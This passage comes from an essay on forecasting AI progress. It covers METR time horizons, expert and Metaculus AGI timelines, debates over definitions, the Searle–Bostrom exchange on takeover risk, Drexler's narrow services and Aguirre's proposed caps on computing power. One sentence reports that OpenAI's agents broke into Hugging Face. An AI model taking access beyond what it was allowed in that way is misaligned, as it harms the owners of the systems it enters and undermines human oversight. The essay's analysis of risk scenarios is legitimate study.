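chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

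Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how strongly length affects success. On METR's software tasks, β is about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, about 65 per cent of half-hour tasks and about 23 per cent of four-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to nine benchmarks and looks separately at Tesla's driving software. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR assumed the same β and calculated the horizon that would produce that score, so many of the estimates are rough.

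| Domain | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | |

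Differences in growth rates matter as much as the gaps. A domain 50 times behind software needs about 5.6 doublings to reach software's current level. That would take just under two years at one doubling every four months, but more than nine years at the rate of Tesla's software.

A short horizon doesn't always mean that a model can't work out what to do. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, found that 75 per cent of the failures it examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. For questions about videos, METR could not calculate a sensible horizon because video length made too little difference to accuracy. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 per cent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4 per cent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

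METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and thought even domains with time horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. This supports the idea that AI abilities are broadening steadily, but benchmarks are a biased sample of work. Developers can run and score them cheaply, which also makes them easy to train for, and people may tend to create them for skills that are about to improve. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

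METR therefore expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Extending the software trend to all work assumes either that other skills start close behind or that they improve as fast, and the driving data give reason to doubt the second assumption. A job that combines several skills also can't be fully automated until models are good enough at every one of them. Even within software, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a model to a new employee or an outside contractor, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do the day's work of someone who has spent years learning how their company operates.

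METR's own software trend has become harder to interpret. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and again found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

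METR has too few long tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs enough tasks that are too long for the model as well as enough short ones. The original set had no tasks longer than 16 hours. When a model completes nearly everything in the set, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks. METR also described its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. METR's figures can show that the newest models handle much longer software tasks than those of 2025, but not how much longer, or whether the doubling time has changed again.

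## How the definition changes forecasts of dates and effects

Suppose two forecasters expect machines to reach the human level in nine mental abilities in year 3, and in a tenth, long-term memory, in year 15. Each ability scores 100 once machines reach that level and 0 before. One forecaster defines AGI as an average score of at least 90, so she predicts it for year 3. The other requires the human level in every ability, so he predicts it for year 15. Their dates are twelve years apart, although they agree on when machines will reach the human level in each ability.

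A definition can also hide a disagreement. If a third forecaster expects the tenth ability in year 8 but uses the average, she will predict AGI for year 3 as well, even though she and the first forecaster differ by seven years on when memory will arrive.

Surveys use thresholds that cover either most tasks or all of them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that used both. One definition requires machines collectively to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Another requires them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines could meet the first definition without ever managing the remaining tasks.

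### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some of them estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and excluded advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury.

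The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reach a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"), a Hungarian press report on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The 1,580 researchers in that analysis answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 and Astra. About 10 per cent of those invited replied. The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

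In the ten-ability example, the later date goes with the harder condition, but that is not true of these columns. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. The date for tasks should therefore be the same as the date for occupations or later, but it is decades earlier. Deciding what to do next is also a task, so a worker's need to do that on top of the job's other tasks doesn't explain the difference.

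The difference between the task and occupation forecasts must come mostly from the questions, since differing views about progress can't explain much of it either. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the questions. With 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations, the two groups should have held similar views on average.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two questions got different answers, but they mention two differences that might matter. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Before the question about all occupations, they had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking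 about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, adds that people may have expected humans to keep at least one job, perhaps by law. Respondents were told to consider only feasibility, but they may not have followed that instruction.

Asking the question differently can move the forecast date a long way, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents estimated when the chance would reach 50 per cent, and the other half estimated the chance at fixed times, such as 20 years ahead. For machines doing every task, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

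AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* later combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, averaged them in a different way, and got a median of 2073. That is a fairer summary than the date for tasks alone, which is reported far more often, but it is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right.

### Three questions about general AI

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out the conditions for both. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with very good records on other questions) about AGI, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

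| Question | Main conditions | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a typed Turing test, scores 90% on questions that need everyday knowledge, reaches the 75th percentile in a school mathematics exam, and explores all 24 rooms of an old video game within 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with pictures and sound, assembles a complicated model car, answers questions in 57 subjects, and solves 90% of a set of programming problems | October 2032 |
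| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | A product on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The Metaculus medians are from its list of questions on 26 July 2026, before Astra's release.

The question about general AI applies both kinds of threshold from the ten-ability example to 57 subjects. The system must average at least 90 per cent across them and score at least 75 per cent in each, so a high score in law can't make up for a failing score in chemistry.

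Both Metaculus questions require a "unified" system. In the wording Matuschak reproduces in his notes, it must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems" that each specialise in one of the tests. This is meant to exclude a bundle of narrow programs, but it doesn't guarantee much breadth. A developer could further train an existing language model on the four tests for weakly general AI. The resulting single network could discuss its own answers, but it might be no better than before at anything else.

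The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI will exist before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. On that assumption, the median date is 2050. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the 50 per cent the experts gave for 2050 and the 75 per cent they gave for 2065, so their unconditional median is about 2057.

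The question is about when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and only indirectly about when it will exist. A footnote on the same page describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

Forecasts of what a panel will say are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum discussion of the same panel's earlier work, records that the institute corrected one such figure after readers complained. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the institute had presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The two differ because an expert certain that progress would be slow might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

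### Separating definitions from disagreements

Different definitions probably account for almost all of the four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates. Many of the same people answer both questions, and the question with the later date has extra requirements, including a robot that can build a model car.

The 18-year gap between Metaculus's date for general AI and the institute's date for AGI is harder to attribute, because both the forecasters and the conditions differ. The institute's question requires no physical skill, yet its date is much later. The "every occupation" condition is a good reason for the later date, since one profession in which machines lag is enough to delay AGI, as memory was in the ten-ability example. But the institute's panel may also expect slower progress than Metaculus forecasters do. We could find out only by asking both groups the same question.

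The median expert on the panel gave 2030 as the year when AI will complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80 per cent success, and 2050 as the year for AGI. Because the same people answered both questions, the 20-year gap reflects how much more the second one demands. For the eight-hour tasks, the superforecasters said 2028 and the general public 2037. Since all three groups answered the same question, those differences mostly reflect different expectations about progress.

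Even with a fixed definition, researchers can disagree about what its words mean. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about AI's biggest risk"), a Romanian news report, describes a small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22 per cent thought such a system already existed, and about 4 per cent thought nobody could ever build one. Some of them must disagree about what AI can do, but they may also disagree about how many tasks make a "wide range".

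A precise target makes disagreement about progress easier to see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. The experts all knew what counted as solving one, but a quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of doing so by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent. The review adds that AI experts have no track record in predicting AGI, so nobody knows whose forecasts to trust.

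### Must a dangerous machine have real desires?

Forecasts about AI also concern what it will do to people. In 2014, Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for The New York Review of Books. Bostrom describes a machine that becomes extremely good at planning and science, improves its own design, and pursues its goal in ways that treat people as resources or competitors. Searle thought this was "not a real danger". His reasoning was roughly as follows:

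1. A machine that sets out by itself to destroy us must have a real motive for doing so.
2. Nothing can have a real motive without being conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious, however they behave.
4. So no computer will set out to destroy us.

He accepted that a person might program robots to kill, and that only behaviour matters in a computer that flies an aircraft or plays chess. But he thought a malicious superintelligence was different, because the malice would have to be real.

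The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) that Searle had it backwards, because the danger lies in what a machine does. He noted that self-driving cars are dangerous enough for Google to have put great effort into making them safe. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, points out that Bostrom doesn't assume malice. Bostrom says in a footnote that whether the machine has "true intentionality" is irrelevant to his concerns.

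In a passage that MIRI quotes, Stuart Russell explains that a system pursuing an objective will often push everything the objective leaves out to an extreme, so it could cause harm without malice. For example, a program instructed to minimise delivery times, with no mention of safety, may send vans through residential streets at full speed.

MIRI cites the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty code made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost the company $440 million. MIRI also imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue. This person would want to know how well Deep Blue plays, and wouldn't care whether it really counts as a chess player.

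These replies refute Searle's first premise if "setting out to destroy us" means acting in a way that reliably leads to our destruction. The trading losses would be just as large even if Searle is right about every machine's inner life, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they had beliefs about it. But Bostrom's scenario could still be unlikely, even though it doesn't require malice. As MIRI says, Bostrom's argument assumes that people can build something like Deep Blue that works on the world at large, and that a mismatch between what its designers wanted and what they wrote won't just make it useless.

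Understanding in another sense, that of having an accurate model of the world, does matter for forecasts. The Manhattan networks with a poor map of the city failed on detours, and a machine with a poor model of the world might fail at long plans in the same way. This doesn't support Searle's argument, which assumes a program whose answers are as good as a person's.

### Large effects from narrow systems

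Bostrom's scenario involves a single system of great generality, but the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs to build one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future of "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources, and delivers the result. Some services help develop new ones, so when no existing service can do a task, people use AI to build one that can. Together, the services might eventually cover every task people want done, without any single system that has its own goals across all of them.

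Drexler's model shows why it matters whether a definition requires one system or allows many. Machines that together could do every task would satisfy AI Impacts' question, but they might never satisfy Metaculus's, which requires a unified system. In the future Drexler describes, people could see all the economic effects they associate with AGI while the Metaculus question remained unresolved.

One objection is that some jobs don't divide neatly into separate tasks. Running a company for ten years means keeping an overall aim in view and changing the plan as things go wrong. In Drexler's account, people could do this and call on AI services as needed, but people are slow. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that firms that let AI act for itself will therefore outcompete those that only ask it for advice.

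The history of language models also fits Drexler's account poorly, since their breadth didn't come from building up a collection of specialised services. But people can still use a general model for limited jobs. A programmer who asks one to fix a single bug and then closes the session is using it as a service in Drexler's sense. His account is therefore better at describing how people might use AI than at predicting how they would build it.

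AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can have large effects. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding a protein's shape by experiment could take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered a competition to predict shapes that the organisers knew from experiments but had not published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experiment. By 2022, its makers had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as experiments had determined.

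Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. According to the prize announcement, more than two million people in 190 countries had used the program. Yet AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or plan an experiment. A forecast about predicting protein shapes would have helped people anticipate AlphaFold's arrival and effects, but no definition of AGI would have.

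The work a narrow system doesn't do limits its effect on a field. Knowing a protein's shape can help a chemist look for a drug, but the drug still has to pass clinical trials, which take years. A narrow system transforms a whole field only if its one task was what was slowing the field down.

### Can powerful tools stay narrow?

If narrow systems can do so much good, people might choose to build only those. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, made this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He would let developers build systems that are strong in one or two of these respects, but not all three. This would allow AlphaFold, which is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, and self-driving cars, which are autonomous but can only drive.

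To enforce this, he proposes limits on computing power, including a cap of about 10²⁷ operations for training a model, ten thousand times the figure in the European Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. He would also make developers fully liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and give lighter treatment to those that clearly don't. Aguirre favours specialised systems because people can control them more easily, while Goldfeder and colleagues favour them because they expect them to perform better.

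The line seems unlikely to hold. Autonomy is probably its weakest point, because developers can add it after training. A language model that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that carries out its answers, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. A regulator who had approved the model as a tool would already have approved most of the system that makes up the agent.

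Generality can also be useful for narrow work. A good coding assistant has to understand what customers want, so a developer who leaves out everything except code may build a worse product than a competitor who doesn't. A cap on computation also becomes less effective as training methods improve, because the same abilities then take fewer operations. Aguirre could correctly reply that a cap would still slow developers down and that it can be lowered. But each reduction would require a new agreement, and the companies affected would have more to lose.

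Narrow systems can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed their software for designing medicines to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, and designing a molecule is only part of producing a weapon. But a rule that covered only systems combining autonomy, generality and intelligence would not have applied to this program.

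### When to forecast AGI and when to name a capability

A forecast should use a definition of AGI if the effect it predicts depends on machines having no important gaps. For example, people who lose one kind of work can move into another as long as machines are bad at some valuable jobs. An average score could hide those jobs, so the forecast needs a threshold for every occupation, and it should say whether one system must meet every threshold or many systems can meet them together. A forecast about a law or contract that mentions AGI should use the definition in that document, even if it is unusual.

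Forecasts of most other effects are more useful when they name the specific capability involved. A bank worried about cyberattacks needs to know when AI will be able to break into systems like its own, and at what cost, rather than when AI will also be able to do unrelated tasks such as teaching music. One commenter on the 2023 results AI Impacts posted made the same point about extinction, arguing that AI could kill everyone before it could do every task or every job. If that is possible, anyone who times their preparations to the AGI date could be too late.

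Specific forecasts can also be tested sooner. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The experts could see within weeks that they had probably been too cautious. Nobody will be able to check the AGI forecast of 2050 for a long time. However, a specific target may be the wrong one, since success on tidy software tasks doesn't guarantee success in a messy office. Forecasts should therefore target a capability as close as possible to the effect that matters.

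Neither kind of forecast gives the date of the effect, because people also need time to adopt what machines can do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of it by 2034. He then gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. An office worker who plans her career around the first date could expect the change about a decade too early.
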